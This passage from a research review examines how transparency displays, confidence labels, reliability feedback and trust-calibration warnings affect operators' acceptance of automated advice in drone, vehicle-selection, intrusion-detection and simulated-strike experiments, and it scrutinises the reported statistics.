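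The strict definition of a hit complicates that conclusion, because participants who accepted a correct plan but misjudged the information also lost the hit, and that would not normally be called disuse. The high display may have helped partly because it made the information easier to judge. The researchers found the same effects on the 90 missions that were identical for both aids, so the result is not explained by the poorer aid giving participants more flawed information to find.

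The high display helped much less with misuse. With this display, people using the better aid rejected 65% of wrong plans, while those using the poorer aid rejected 76%. People using the better aid with the medium display rejected 67%, so seeing more of the calculation did not help them catch the aid's mistakes.

It is less certain that the better aid caused extra misuse. With the medium display, error-catching did not differ significantly between the two aids. The 11-point gap appeared only with the high display, in a comparison the researchers had planned in advance, and the overall tests found no effect of reliability, display or their combination. Each participant also had at most 12 wrong plans to reject with the better aid, so one decision could change a person's score by eight points or more.

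Correct decisions were also faster with the high display, taking 13.5 seconds on average compared with 18.0 with the medium display, and participants rated their workload slightly lower. Trust depended on the aid's reliability and not on the display, averaging 3.14 out of 5 for the better aid and 2.30 for the poorer one. Participants therefore had a reasonable sense of how good their aid was overall, but those with the better one still accepted about a third of its wrong plans.

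### Do people check a good aid less?

Gegoff and colleagues explain the misuse using theories of attention in which people look at information more often when they expect it to be useful and less often when it takes effort to obtain. Operators who check the 65% reliable aid's information will find a flaw in about one of every three missions, but with the 90% reliable aid they will find one in only one of every ten. Operators who learn this have less reason to examine the more reliable aid's calculations, even when the screen displays them clearly.

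Decision times fit this account, because people with the better aid and the high display made the fastest correct decisions. But they could have been fast because they skipped the explanation or understood it quickly. The researchers could not tell whether participants ignored the explanation or looked at it without understanding it, and they recommend eye tracking to find out.

*The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023) offers more direct evidence because it measured how often participants verified the advice. Greater transparency reduced both verification and decision time without making decisions more accurate. The paper treats the reduced checking as a benefit, which is reasonable only if the explanation helps people catch the errors they would have found by checking, rather than merely making them feel that they don't need to check.

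The same experiment suggests that checking helps. When a wrong decision was riskier, participants checked more and rejected more of the wrong advice, though they also reported a higher workload.

Any recommendation, however reliable, may also discourage people from examining the evidence. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 142 students. Each completed 60 missions with a recommendation and 60 without one. Some students saw the medium or high display in both halves, so when there was no recommendation they still had the system's calculations but had to reach their own conclusion.

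Students were slightly better at judging whether the calculations were accurate without a recommendation (94% correct) than with one (93%). The difference was statistically significant but too small to explain why people accept a third of an aid's wrong plans. However, both of Gegoff and colleagues' experiments may understate the problem, because participants had to judge the system's information on every mission and so had a reason to check it that most operators would not have.

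In this experiment, leaving out the recommendation made students' decisions worse. They chose the right vehicle on 89% of missions with a recommendation and 85% without one. Some researchers have proposed showing operators only the analysis, to keep them involved in the decision, but the extra information improved students' choices only when it came with a recommendation. With both, they chose correctly on 91% of missions.

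The recommendations were right 82.5% of the time, so students using the aid did better than either the students or the aid alone. By contrast, the students who judged tank images in the multi-drone simulation would have scored higher by accepting every recommendation. Their aid gave no reasons, but these students were also much busier, so the comparison does not show that explanations made the difference.

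### More accurate, or just more agreeable?

An early experiment suggested that explanations had only benefits. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) had participants direct several kinds of uninhabited vehicles with an aid that proposed a first- and second-choice plan for each mission. The first choice was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent. The experiment compared three levels of transparency. Performance, trust and usability ratings rose with each level, while workload and response times did not increase.

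The aid made only three wrong recommendations at each level, so one decision was worth a third of a participant's score for catching errors. The experiment is therefore better evidence about overall performance than about misuse. The aid's mistakes also differed from the Recommender's. Participants had to catch them by comparing the plan with information from elsewhere, as RoboLeader's users did with their commander's messages, instead of looking for a flaw in a chart.

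In 2021, Bhaskara and colleagues found the opposite in a vehicle-management task. According to the summary in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, more transparency made participants more inclined to agree with recommendations, less likely to reject wrong ones and worse at telling good advice from bad. Later experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues in 2023, and by Tatasciore and Loft, fell between these two results. Transparency improved participants' sensitivity (d′), mostly because they accepted more correct advice, but it also made them more inclined to agree.

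In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) pooled six of the Western Australian experiments and found that high transparency raised hit rates, d′ and trust, sped up correct decisions and lowered workload. It did not raise correct rejection rates, and it made participants more inclined to agree with the aid. The pool does not seem to include the 2021 experiment, since d′ rose in all four of the earlier studies it covers, so it cannot explain why transparency made people perform worse in that experiment.

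A similar pattern appears outside vehicle tasks. *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, which found that transparency greatly improved the combined accuracy of people and automation and made people depend on the automation more.

When most of the advice is correct, overall accuracy can rise even as misuse grows. If an aid is 80% reliable, a four-point rise in the hit rate adds 3.2 points to overall accuracy, while a four-point fall in the correct rejection rate lowers it by only 0.8 points.

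Explanations helped people reject wrong advice in the first RoboLeader experiment but rarely do so in the vehicle-selection task. This may be because RoboLeader's users could not easily tell what had prompted a proposal unless they saw the reason, whereas in the vehicle-selection task everything needed to check the advice is on the map, whichever display people have. The fuller display only makes checking quicker. No experiment has compared the two situations directly.

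Much of the research on transparency does not address the question. In the systematic review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, only six studies (35%) asked participants to respond to an aid's proposals. Tatasciore and colleagues also note that transparency has not offset the harm that time pressure or additional tasks do to people's use of advice, and an operator in the field would often face both.

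### Letting operators choose how much to see

If people do not read explanations closely, designers could try to change that. One experiment, *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, told participants to slow down and check the display when their trust was poorly calibrated. Tatasciore and colleagues let operators decide when to see an explanation, an approach they call adaptable transparency. They reasoned that someone who asks for more information probably thinks it is worth having, and so should read it more carefully than someone who gets it automatically.

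In the first of two experiments, 73 undergraduates completed 150 missions with an 80% reliable Recommender. The computer assigned the low or high display at random for 100 of these, and participants chose the display for the other 50. They first had six seconds to look at the weights and hazards, without seeing the vehicles' scores or the advice, and rated how difficult the mission looked. They then had up to 24 seconds to select a vehicle.

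When they had a choice, participants asked for the high display on only 39% of missions, although it took no extra time and added little clutter. Twelve never asked for it, four asked every time and the other 57 varied. They tended to choose it for missions that looked harder, rating those missions 5.5 out of 10 for difficulty on average, compared with 3.9 for missions where they chose the low display.

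The researchers also labelled each mission as low or high risk, and cut participants' cash bonuses by more for wrong decisions on high-risk missions. This made little difference to what participants chose to see, as they asked for the high display on 40% of high-risk missions and 37% of low-risk ones. An earlier experiment with the same kind of incentive found that it made people check more. Participants here seem to have asked for an explanation when they doubted their own ability to decide, rather than when a mistake would cost them more.

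Having the choice did not make them better at telling good advice from bad.

| First experiment | Low display | High display | Participant's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 88% | 92% | 91% |
| Response bias (c) | −0.30 | −0.48 | −0.42 |

Neither d′ nor the correct rejection rate differed significantly between the three conditions. The high display therefore made participants more willing to agree with the advice but no better at judging it. This is the clearest example in the series of an explanation acting mainly as persuasion.

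It was also unusual because earlier experiments had found that the high display improved d′. Tatasciore and colleagues suspected that the six-second preview and the random switching between displays had prevented participants from learning to use the charts well. In a second experiment, with 88 new participants, they removed the preview and the risk labels and used each display for a separate block of 50 missions. In the block with a choice, the low display appeared first and participants could click a button to see more at any point.

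Participants clicked the button on 43% of missions. Twenty-one never clicked it and 12 clicked it every time. Hit rates were again higher with the high display than with the low one, and correct decisions were faster, but correct rejection rates did not change. Letting people choose still did not improve accuracy over either fixed display.

Practice may have mattered more than choice. In the first block, d′ was about the same whichever display people had. In the last block, it was higher for those using the high display than for those using the low one (d = 0.60). The blocks compared different people, so this is only suggestive, but a possible explanation is that people need dozens of missions to learn where to look. Tatasciore and colleagues also report unpublished data in which people who were better at controlling their attention benefited more from the high display.

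The low uptake does not prove that participants asked for too little help. They asked mainly on hard missions, where mistakes are more likely anyway, so comparing their accuracy with and without the explanation would be misleading. In an earlier experiment that Tatasciore and colleagues review, participants requested information on 68% of trials. They decided faster and reported more trust than people who had to step through all the information, and were about as accurate. Letting operators choose may therefore save time compared with making them read everything, even if it does not help them catch more errors.

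### Asking the aid questions

Large language models let operators ask about an alert in ordinary language instead of searching through charts. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, August 2026) compared the two approaches. The study's system used machine learning to detect cyberattacks on drones from network traffic and flight data. Participants reviewed its verdicts after the event to decide whether each was right and what had caused the alert.

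The 57 participants, all with some experience of AI or machine learning, formed three equal groups. One group saw only the system's verdict. Another had a dashboard of charts showing which measurements most influenced the verdict and what would have changed it. This group could also alter the measurements to see how the verdict changed. The third group could get the same evidence by typing questions. A language model, Llama 3.1, identified the kind of explanation requested, ran the corresponding analysis and summarised the result in prose.

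All participants reviewed the same 20 alerts, and the system was wrong about six of them. The researchers chose the alerts so that the system's stated confidence did not predict whether it was right. Participants made a judgment before and after using the interface, so the researchers could see when they changed their minds and whether they should have.

They measured warranted agreement as the share of cases in which a participant who was initially wrong switched to the system's correct verdict. They also measured how often a participant who was initially right kept that judgment when the system was wrong. The table shows the remainder of these latter cases as unwarranted agreement, in which participants gave up a correct judgment for the system's wrong verdict.

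| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that agreed with the system | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Warranted agreement | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Unwarranted agreement | 43% | 71% | 89% |
| Correct decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Both kinds of explanation made people more likely to follow the system, whether or not it was right. When the system contradicted a correct judgment, participants who could ask it questions through a conversational interface kept that judgment only 11% of the time. Their decisions were 71% accurate, which was better than those of people given no explanation. But accepting every verdict from the system would have been 70% accurate, so their oversight added almost nothing.

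They did not seem to notice, since they rated their explanations slightly more useful than the dashboard group did (4.10 against 3.90) and reported nearly the same trust (4.23 against 4.20). Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fluent prose made the advice easier to accept and its uncertainty harder to see, whereas charts and raw data may have encouraged people to examine the data themselves.

But the evidence that conversation is worse than a dashboard is weak. The researchers tested whether the three groups differed overall but did not compare the two interfaces directly. Unwarranted agreement was measured on at most six decisions per person, and it varied so much between people that the gap between 71% and 89% could be due to chance. Most of the test statistics are also much larger than the published averages and spreads would normally produce with 57 participants, so the differences may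 be less certain than the reported significance levels imply.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend making it harder for operators to agree with the system when its confidence is low, for example by requiring them to match its claim to a particular trend in a chart before they can confirm a response. They did not test this. It would make operators look at the evidence, but the conversational interface would lose some of the speed and ease that participants liked. It would also work only if low confidence were a good sign that the system might be wrong, and the researchers deliberately designed their 20 alerts so that it was not.

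## Telling operators how reliable the advice is

Explanations take time to read, and people who read them may still accept wrong advice. A simpler option is to tell operators how likely the advice is to be correct. Operators can learn the aid's overall reliability before they start work, see its confidence in each recommendation, find out after each decision whether the advice was right, or get a warning when they seem to trust the aid too much or too little.

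### Stating the aid's reliability in advance

Soldiers use combat identification systems to avoid shooting at their own side. Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot* describes a kind that many NATO countries use, in which one sensor sends a query and another replies. If no reply comes, the target could be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose equipment has failed.

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, tested whether people use an identification aid better when they know how reliable it is. Twenty-four participants decided whether to shoot at simulated targets, with and without an aid whose reliability varied. The researchers told half of the participants how reliable the aid was. These participants matched their readiness to shoot to the aid's reliability better than those who had to work it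 out themselves. People who believed the aid was more reliable trusted it more, and those who trusted it more depended on it more, but belief in its reliability did not correlate with dependence.

Justin Hollands, who works for Canada's defence research agency, told Motherboard about a similar result with an automatic target detector. Participants who knew about the detector's bias were more likely to identify targets in line with that bias, and all participants found targets much better with the detector than without it. Motherboard concluded that soldiers shoot better when they know how far to trust the detector. But a soldier who follows the detector's bias instead of correcting for it will flag too many objects if the detector does.

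A stated figure may also be wrong, because a developer exaggerates or because conditions have changed since the tests. In *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use* (2016), Barg-Walkow and Rogers had participants do two tasks at once with an aid that was 75% reliable. They told some participants that it was 90% reliable, some 75% and the rest 60%. One experiment lasted two days and another four.

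At first, participants expected the aid to be as reliable as they had been told. Those told 90% corrected their view within a day, after which their estimates did not differ from the true figure of 75%. Those told 60% underestimated the aid throughout, even over four days. Both false figures were off by 15 percentage points, so the size of the error does not explain the difference. People may notice an aid's failures more than its successes, which would quickly correct an overestimate but not an underestimate.

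The false figures made little difference to how participants used the aid, and use generally stayed level or rose with experience in all groups. Understating an aid's reliability to keep operators alert may therefore give them a lasting low opinion of it without changing how they use it. The stated figures may have mattered more in the combat identification experiment because the aid's reliability varied and participants had little time to learn it for themselves.

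### The aid's confidence in each recommendation

The vehicle-selection experiment in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* tested confidence information alongside the fuller display. For 67 of the 131 students, the 75% reliable Recommender labelled each recommendation "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". In training, the researchers explained that these labels meant 90% and 60% confidence. The other 64 students saw no labels.

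The two labels appeared equally often. At the stated rates, each block of 100 missions would contain 5 wrong recommendations labelled "highly confident" and 20 labelled "somewhat confident". Students could find four-fifths of the errors by concentrating on the "somewhat confident" half of the missions. The researchers thought this label might prompt students to check the charts, in which case it would help most when the charts showed the Recommender's whole calculation.

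The students clearly used the labels. The table shows how much their behaviour changed, in standard deviations, when the Recommender's advice was labelled somewhat confident rather than highly confident.

| Effect of lower confidence (d) | Low-transparency display | High-transparency display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | −0.46 | −0.46 |
| Wrong advice rejected | +0.47 | +0.31 |
| Lean towards agreeing | −1.01 | −0.72 |
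| Time to reach a correct decision | +0.45 | +0.54 |
| Workload rating | +0.13 | +0.25 |

When the Recommender marked its advice as uncertain, students caught more of its errors but also rejected more of its good advice. They were much less willing to accept advice overall, but their ability to tell good advice from bad (d′) did not differ significantly between the two labels.

Over all 200 missions, these gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Students with labels did no better than those without on any measure, including accuracy, speed, workload and trust. The fuller display did not help them use the labels either. Their d′ did not rise when confidence was low, which suggests that they did not use the extra time to check the charts effectively. They may have hesitated without looking any further, or become more willing to disagree, but the experiment did not record where they looked.

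Even perfect use of the labels would have helped only a little. A student with no other evidence should still accept advice that is 60% reliable, because it is more likely to be right than wrong. The label is useful only to someone who also examines the mission and can adjust how much evidence they need before rejecting the advice.

If all mistakes count equally, the operator with a d′ of 1.29 would be right about 83% of the time and catch 53% of the aid's errors by using the best threshold for each label, compared with 80% and 42% with the best single threshold. An experiment that compares different people could easily miss a gain of this size. With a separate threshold for each label, the operator would also catch only about 15% of the errors labelled "highly confident", because rejecting such advice would rarely be worthwhile.

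Confidence information helped much more in a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, in which an aid advised pilots about ice forming on their aircraft. A graph showed the aid's current confidence and, according to Taylor's *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (2022), how that confidence had changed over time. Pilots who saw the graph were less prone to automation bias than pilots who knew only the aid's overall reliability.

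The aid's confidence was far more informative to the pilots than the Recommender's labels were to the students. According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, the pilots' aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high but only 25% when it was low. Pilots could therefore do well by rejecting all low-confidence advice without checking it, and some reported doing this. They also rejected low-confidence advice that was correct.

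If designers knew that an aid was right only a quarter of the time in certain cases, they would do better to withhold its advice then. The pilots' success is therefore weak evidence that confidence information would help with an aid whose low-confidence advice is still usually right.

The wording of the labels probably does not explain why the students gained nothing. In two studies by Bartlett and McCarley, published in 2017 and 2019, people judged whether an image contained more blue or orange dots. The aid expressed its certainty as a rating, as odds such as 39:1, or as a percentage, and none of these formats improved how people used it.

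How much other work people have may matter more. The studies that found benefits from graded alarms gave participants another task at the same time, and the researchers suggest that people depend more on confidence information when they have little time to check. The students had no other task, so unlike an operator with a queue of images, they could not save time on a "highly confident" mission and spend it on a doubtful one.

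Confidence information can also mislead operators. An aid that never received a report of bad weather will not lower its confidence to account for the weather, and an operator who has learned to accept highly confident advice will probably accept the aid's mistake.

### Learning from results

Operators who find out whether each recommendation was right can estimate the aid's reliability for themselves and notice when it changes. Sarter and Lu (2019) tested this in *Feedback on system or operator performance*, using a target-identification aid whose reliability rose or fell during the task. Ten participants received feedback on the aid's performance and another ten on their own performance, since people's willingness to use an aid also depends on how good they think they are without it.

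Feedback on the aid helped participants adjust their estimates of its reliability in time, especially when a change in reliability was large and long-lasting. It had no detectable effect on their trust ratings or performance, but an experiment with ten people per group would miss all but large effects.

In *Human Behavioral Response to Fluctuating Automation Reliability*, Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues (2022) tracked people's estimates more closely. University students classified vessels on a map as one of six types, such as cargo ships. For each vessel, they gave their own answer and their confidence in it, then saw the aid's answer and accepted or rejected it. After learning the correct answer, they estimated the chance that the aid's next classification would be right.

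In one experiment, the aid's reliability switched between 95% and 55% every 40 vessels for two groups, one starting at 95% and the other at 55%. It stayed at 75% for a third group. In another experiment, the aid was 90% reliable for the first 40 vessels, fell to 70%, 50% or 30% for the next 40, and returned to 90% for the last 80. The researchers did not warn the students about these changes.

On average, students' estimates moved towards the aid's true reliability but lagged behind it and never fully caught up. The estimates also jumped up or down with the latest result. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, looked for a rule that could produce both patterns. They compared several models of learning using data from 240 students in these two experiments and a similar earlier one. The models that did best overall used this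 formula:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (result − old estimate)

The result is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong. The learning rate, α, determines how far one result moves the estimate. The best model has two estimates, one that updates slowly and one that updates quickly. The person normally reports the slow estimate, but switches to the fast one when the two differ by more than a threshold, because a large gap suggests that the aid has changed.

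Students whose aid began at 95% reliability had average learning rates of 0.03 and 0.35 and an average threshold of 0.30. The table uses these values for a student who starts with both estimates at 80%.

| Latest result | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | Estimate the student reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Wrong | 78% | 52% | 78% |
| Wrong | 75% | 34% | 34% |
| Right | 76% | 57% | 76% |

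One error barely affects the reported estimate, a second in a row cuts it by more than half, and one success then restores nearly all of it. A student who updates this way can overreact to a short run of bad luck and still be slow to recognise a lasting change.

At a learning rate of 0.03, the slow estimate closes half the gap to the aid's new reliability after about 23 results. After 40 results, the length of one phase in these experiments, about 30% of the gap remains. A RoboLeader user, who received six proposals in half an hour, would need nearly two hours to see 23 results, and would see them only if someone reported whether each proposal had been right.

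Individual students varied widely around these averages. Strickland and colleagues found a clearly best-fitting model for 83% of the students. Among these, the share whose estimates best fitted a model with no learning ranged from 7% to 47% across groups. It was highest in the group whose aid's reliability fell only from 90% to 70%. Some students may not have noticed such a small, temporary decline.

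Telling people the aid's past reliability gave them a better starting estimate, but one still below the stated figure. In the experiment with the temporary drop, the researchers told students that the aid had been 90% reliable in the past. According to the model, these students started with estimates of about 80%, compared with about 70% in the experiment with repeated switches, where students received no figure.

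### Whether trust recovers after failures

In the vessel experiments, when the aid became highly reliable again after a period of low reliability, students rated it lower than they would have without that period. They mostly accepted its advice when they thought the aid was more likely to be right than they were, but their acceptance followed these estimates less closely after a period of low reliability. Hutchinson and colleagues note that this matters for training, because an operator's stated opinion of an aid may then poorly predict what the operator will do.

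Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues (2024), in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, studied aids that steadily improved or deteriorated. Participants judged whether blue or orange covered more of an image split 51 to 49, and an aid recommended an answer. Over 300 images, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Trust fell in both groups, including the one whose aid was improving. In a second experiment, where reliability rose from 70% to 100%, trust increased.

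The researchers conclude that trust is hard to rebuild after people have used a poor aid, and that people should start using an aid only when it is reliable enough. But these participants never found out which answers were correct, so they could judge the aid only by how often it agreed with them. Suppose a participant can identify the colour 70% of the time without help. They would agree with a 50% reliable aid on half of the images and with a perfect aid on 70%. If they were sure of their own answers, the perfect aid would still seem wrong on 30% of the images. The decline in trust may therefore reflect how hard it was to notice that the aid had improved, rather than lasting distrust.

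Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, repeated the colour task but asked for an answer both before and after the advice, so they could measure how often participants who disagreed with the aid switched to its answer. Participants switched more often as the aid improved and less often as it got worse, but trust ratings from the 80 participants in the analysis did not change significantly in either group.

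The paper presents this as evidence that dependence follows reliability even when trust doesn't, but the adjustment was small. The share of disagreements in which participants switched changed by about two or three percentage points per block, or 10 to 15 points over the experiment, while the aid's reliability changed by 50 points. Neither group's trend was statistically significant on its own, although the two trends differed from each other.

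In Holland and Neyedli (2025), *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, 80 people learned the correct colour after every image, but their trust did not change as the aid went from 50% to 100% reliable or the reverse. This suggests that missing results are not the main reason trust fails to follow reliability. People who started with the perfect aid trusted it more throughout, even when it was no better than chance. The test behind this comparison appears to treat each participant's six blocks as if they came from different people, so the gap between the groups is less certain than reported.

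Participants' accuracy rose and fell with the aid's reliability. Holland and Neyedli interpret this as a sign of complacency, particularly among those who started with a good aid. However, anyone who follows an aid to some extent will be less accurate when it becomes less reliable, even if they check it carefully.

Results changed people's estimates in the vessel task but not their trust in the colour task. One likely reason is that the two tasks used different questions. Students in the vessel task estimated the chance that the aid's next answer would be right, whereas participants in the colour task rated how far they agreed that they could trust the system. Sarter and Lu's participants likewise revised their estimates of the aid's reliability without changing their trust ratings. People may track an aid's successes and failures fairly accurately without changing their general attitude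 towards it. Students in the vessel task also gave a new estimate after every result, which may have kept their attention on the aid's record.

### Warning operators that their trust looks wrong

Instead of leaving operators to work out that their trust is wrong, software could tell them. It would first have to detect the problem, and few operators will stop to fill in a questionnaire. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, propose a rule that uses only what the operator does. Let A be the chance that the aid will do a task correctly and M the chance that the operator will do it correctly by hand. Let a and m be the operator's own estimates of these chances. Then:

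- trust is too high if a > m while A < M
- trust is too low if a < m while A > M

Software cannot observe a or m, but it can infer which is larger from the operator's choice. An operator who hands a task to the aid presumably thinks the aid will do it better, so a > m. If the software also has data showing that the operator is in fact better at the task, it can infer that the operator trusts the aid too much.

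Okamura and Yamada tried the rule in an online experiment with a simulated drone that inspected roads for potholes. At each checkpoint, participants could let the drone inspect the road or examine a picture themselves, which took longer. The researchers told them that people were right about 75% of the time. The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather, which lasted for the first six checkpoints. Then a thunderstorm began and the drone's reliability fell to 50%. An indicator on the screen showed its reliability throughout.

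Participants got a warning if they chose automatic inspection during the storm and had also chosen it at one or both of the previous two checkpoints. Depending on the group, the warning was a red warning triangle, a falling tone, a cartoon drone with expressive eyes, or a speech bubble with the words "This choice might not be a good idea." A fifth group got no warning.

| Warning | Inspected by hand, good weather | Inspected by hand, storm | Correct reports, storm |
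|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red triangle | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Cartoon drone | 20% | 37% | 62% |
| Speech bubble | 17% | 63% | 72% |

Participants with no warning kept using the drone even though they could see the storm and the indicator. This suggests that simply displaying an aid's current reliability isn't enough, at least over a short mission. Every group with a warning inspected more by hand during the storm than before it, but only the speech bubble led to significantly more manual inspection than no warning. That group was also better at telling roads with potholes from roads without, with a d′ of 0.92 compared with 0.38. According to Taylor's presentation, every kind of warning led to better calibration than none, but these comparisons don't fully support that claim.

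The accuracy figures are less conclusive because the differences between the five groups could be due to chance, but they roughly match what the switch to manual inspection would produce. Participants who inspected by hand during the storm were right about 86% of the time. Someone who inspected by hand at 63% of checkpoints and left the rest to the drone would be right about 73% of the time, close to the 72% in the speech-bubble group.

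Of the experiment's 194 participants, 78 flew the drone too far off course to finish the task, so the analysis covers only 116, with 18 to 29 in each group. The experiment also tested only warnings about too much trust.

The rule would be harder to apply outside the laboratory. Okamura and Yamada controlled the drone's reliability and designed the pictures so that people would outperform it in the storm, so their warnings correctly compared people with the drone. Taylor, who works for a defence contractor, describes an attempt to apply the idea to fighter pilots supervising software that flies their aircraft in a simulated dogfight. One display estimated the chance of winning in the next 30 seconds. This estimate was hard to compute and had to be reliable itself to be useful. The software also reassessed the fight several times a second, so the designers had to slow the display to a speed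 people could follow.

An operator may also choose the aid to save time or to free attention for another task, without trusting it more than themselves. Okamura and Yamada suggest allowing for this by multiplying M by a factor γ, which is below 1 when the operator would rather not do the task by hand. With an M of 75%, an A of 50% and a γ of 0.6, the adjusted value of M is 45%, so choosing the aid no longer counts as too much trust. But someone has to set γ, and a value that is too low would suppress warnings the operator needs. In the vessel experiments, people's choices also matched their beliefs less well after the aid had performed badly, which is when a warning system would most need to infer those beliefs correctly.

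Other researchers are working on different ways to decide when to step in. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, used data from 51 people supervising simulated search robots to build a model that estimates trust from the robots' performance. The model allows trust to fall and rise at different rates, and could reduce the need for questionnaires. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* describes Pred-RC, a method that decides when to show a person confidence information by predicting whether they will rely on the machine with it and without it.

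### Why "slow down and check" did not help

In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, Tatasciore and Loft (2025) tested a different kind of warning in the vehicle-selection task, a message telling participants to slow down and check the display. Participants who could receive the message were no more accurate at accepting and rejecting advice than a comparison group without it, and they did not benefit more from the fuller display than that group did.

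The two experiments disagree less than they seem to, because Okamura and Yamada also found no significant difference in overall accuracy. Their clearest result is that a warning changed which method people chose. To improve on Tatasciore and Loft's measure, participants had to judge the advice itself more accurately.

The warnings also differed in what participants could do in response. The speech bubble marked a particular choice as probably a mistake, and the alternative was obvious and much better. During the storm, switching to manual inspection raised the chance of a correct report from 50% to about 86%. After the message to slow down, participants had the same two vehicles and the same charts, with no hint of whether there was an error or where it was. Someone who had already looked at the charts and missed an error could slow down, look again and still miss it.

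Timing may also have mattered. The drone suddenly got worse after participants had grown used to relying on it, so a warning could break that habit when it no longer made sense. If an aid stays mostly accurate, participants who check again will usually find nothing wrong, and they may pay less attention to repeated messages, as people do with false alarms.

To make the vehicle-selection warning as specific as the speech bubble, the software would have to detect that Plan A is probably wrong, and it could then recommend Plan B instead. Similarly, the drone could have handed the inspection to the participant as soon as it became less reliable than they were.

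## Random advice in a simulated drone strike

Students in the vessel experiments could estimate their aid's reliability because they saw the correct answer every time. After a real strike, people may never find out who was in the building. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested how people treat advice when they never learn whether it was right. The advice came from a robot, and participants did not know it was random.

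### The task and the results

Each participant was in charge of an armed drone that flew itself to 12 destinations. At each one, the participant saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian symbol. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried.

Participants identified each target as "enemy" or "civilian" and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, then heard the robot's opinion. The robot agreed with them at half of the destinations and disagreed at the other half, in a fixed order that did not depend on who was right. Participants then identified the target and rated their confidence again. The robot told them once more whether it agreed, and they chose whether to fire a missile or withdraw.

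To make the decisions feel grave, the researchers showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage after a drone strike. They also explained that sparing an enemy would lead to civilian deaths, so participants could not protect civilians by never firing. The researchers did not intend the task to model how armed forces identify targets, and they write that it bears no resemblance to real procedures.

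The first experiment took place in a laboratory with 135 undergraduates, who met a life-sized humanoid robot either in person or as a projection on a screen. The second took place online with 423 American adults, whose average age was 42, and used three virtual robots.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First identification correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Identification reversed when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
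| Identification reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decision about firing went against the first identification when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final identification correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Change in confidence when the robot agreed and the participant kept their answer | +16.0 | +16.1 |
| Change in confidence when the robot disagreed and the participant kept their answer | −9.5 | −8.4 |

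The reversal rates are percentages of disagreements, and each participant had six disagreements. UC Merced's *Study* (2024), a press release from the researchers' university, instead reports that about two-thirds of people let a robot change their minds. That is a different claim, because the same person could defer to the robot at some destinations and overrule it at others.

The release also reports that the share of correct choices fell from about 70% to about 50%, but those figures cover only the cases where the robot disagreed with the participant. When the robot agreed, nearly all participants kept their answer, so accuracy could hardly change. Over all 12 destinations in the first experiment, accuracy would have fallen from 72% to about 63%.

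Random agreement did a different kind of harm by raising participants' confidence by 16 points, even though it carried no information. An operator who feels surer after a worthless second opinion may be less inclined to look for a better one.

In both experiments, participants gave up an "enemy" identification more readily than a "civilian" one. Holbrook and colleagues interpret this as reluctance to kill, even in a simulation, and suggest that people may resist bad advice to harm someone more than bad advice to hold back. The pattern appeared even though the instructions had presented withdrawing from an enemy as deadly too.

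### Did participants know when to give way?

If participants had reversed their answers without any sense of whether they had been right, simple arithmetic would predict their final accuracy. Let p be the share of first answers that were correct and r the share that participants reversed when the robot disagreed. With only two possible answers, reversing a right one makes it wrong and reversing a wrong one makes it right, so:

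accuracy after disagreement = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r

For the first experiment, this gives 0.721 × 0.417 + 0.279 × 0.583, or about 46%. The actual figure was 53.8%, so participants had some ability to tell when to defer.

The same figures can be used to estimate how well participants distinguished good corrections from bad ones, assuming that their first answers were correct equally often whether or not the robot then disagreed. To reach 53.8%, they must have reversed about 72% of their wrong answers and 53% of their right ones. Using these as the hit rate and the share of wrong advice accepted gives a d′ of about 0.5, which indicates a weak ability to do so, and a c of about −0.3, which indicates that they leaned towards the robot.

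Confidence probably helped some participants stick to their answers when the robot disagreed. In the first experiment, those who did so had rated their confidence at 66 on average, compared with 49 for those who reversed. Those who reversed were no surer afterwards, with an average confidence of 48. They seem to have followed the robot while still doubting that it was right.

The second experiment's figures do not fit together.

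| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy expected if reversals had nothing to do with being right | 46.3% | 44.8% |
| Accuracy reported | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Wrong first answers reversed (implied) | 72% | 62% |
| Right first answers reversed (implied) | 53% | 70% |

An accuracy of 41.3% would mean that participants gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. But Holbrook and colleagues report that participants in both experiments gave up wrong answers more often, so accuracy should have been above 45%.

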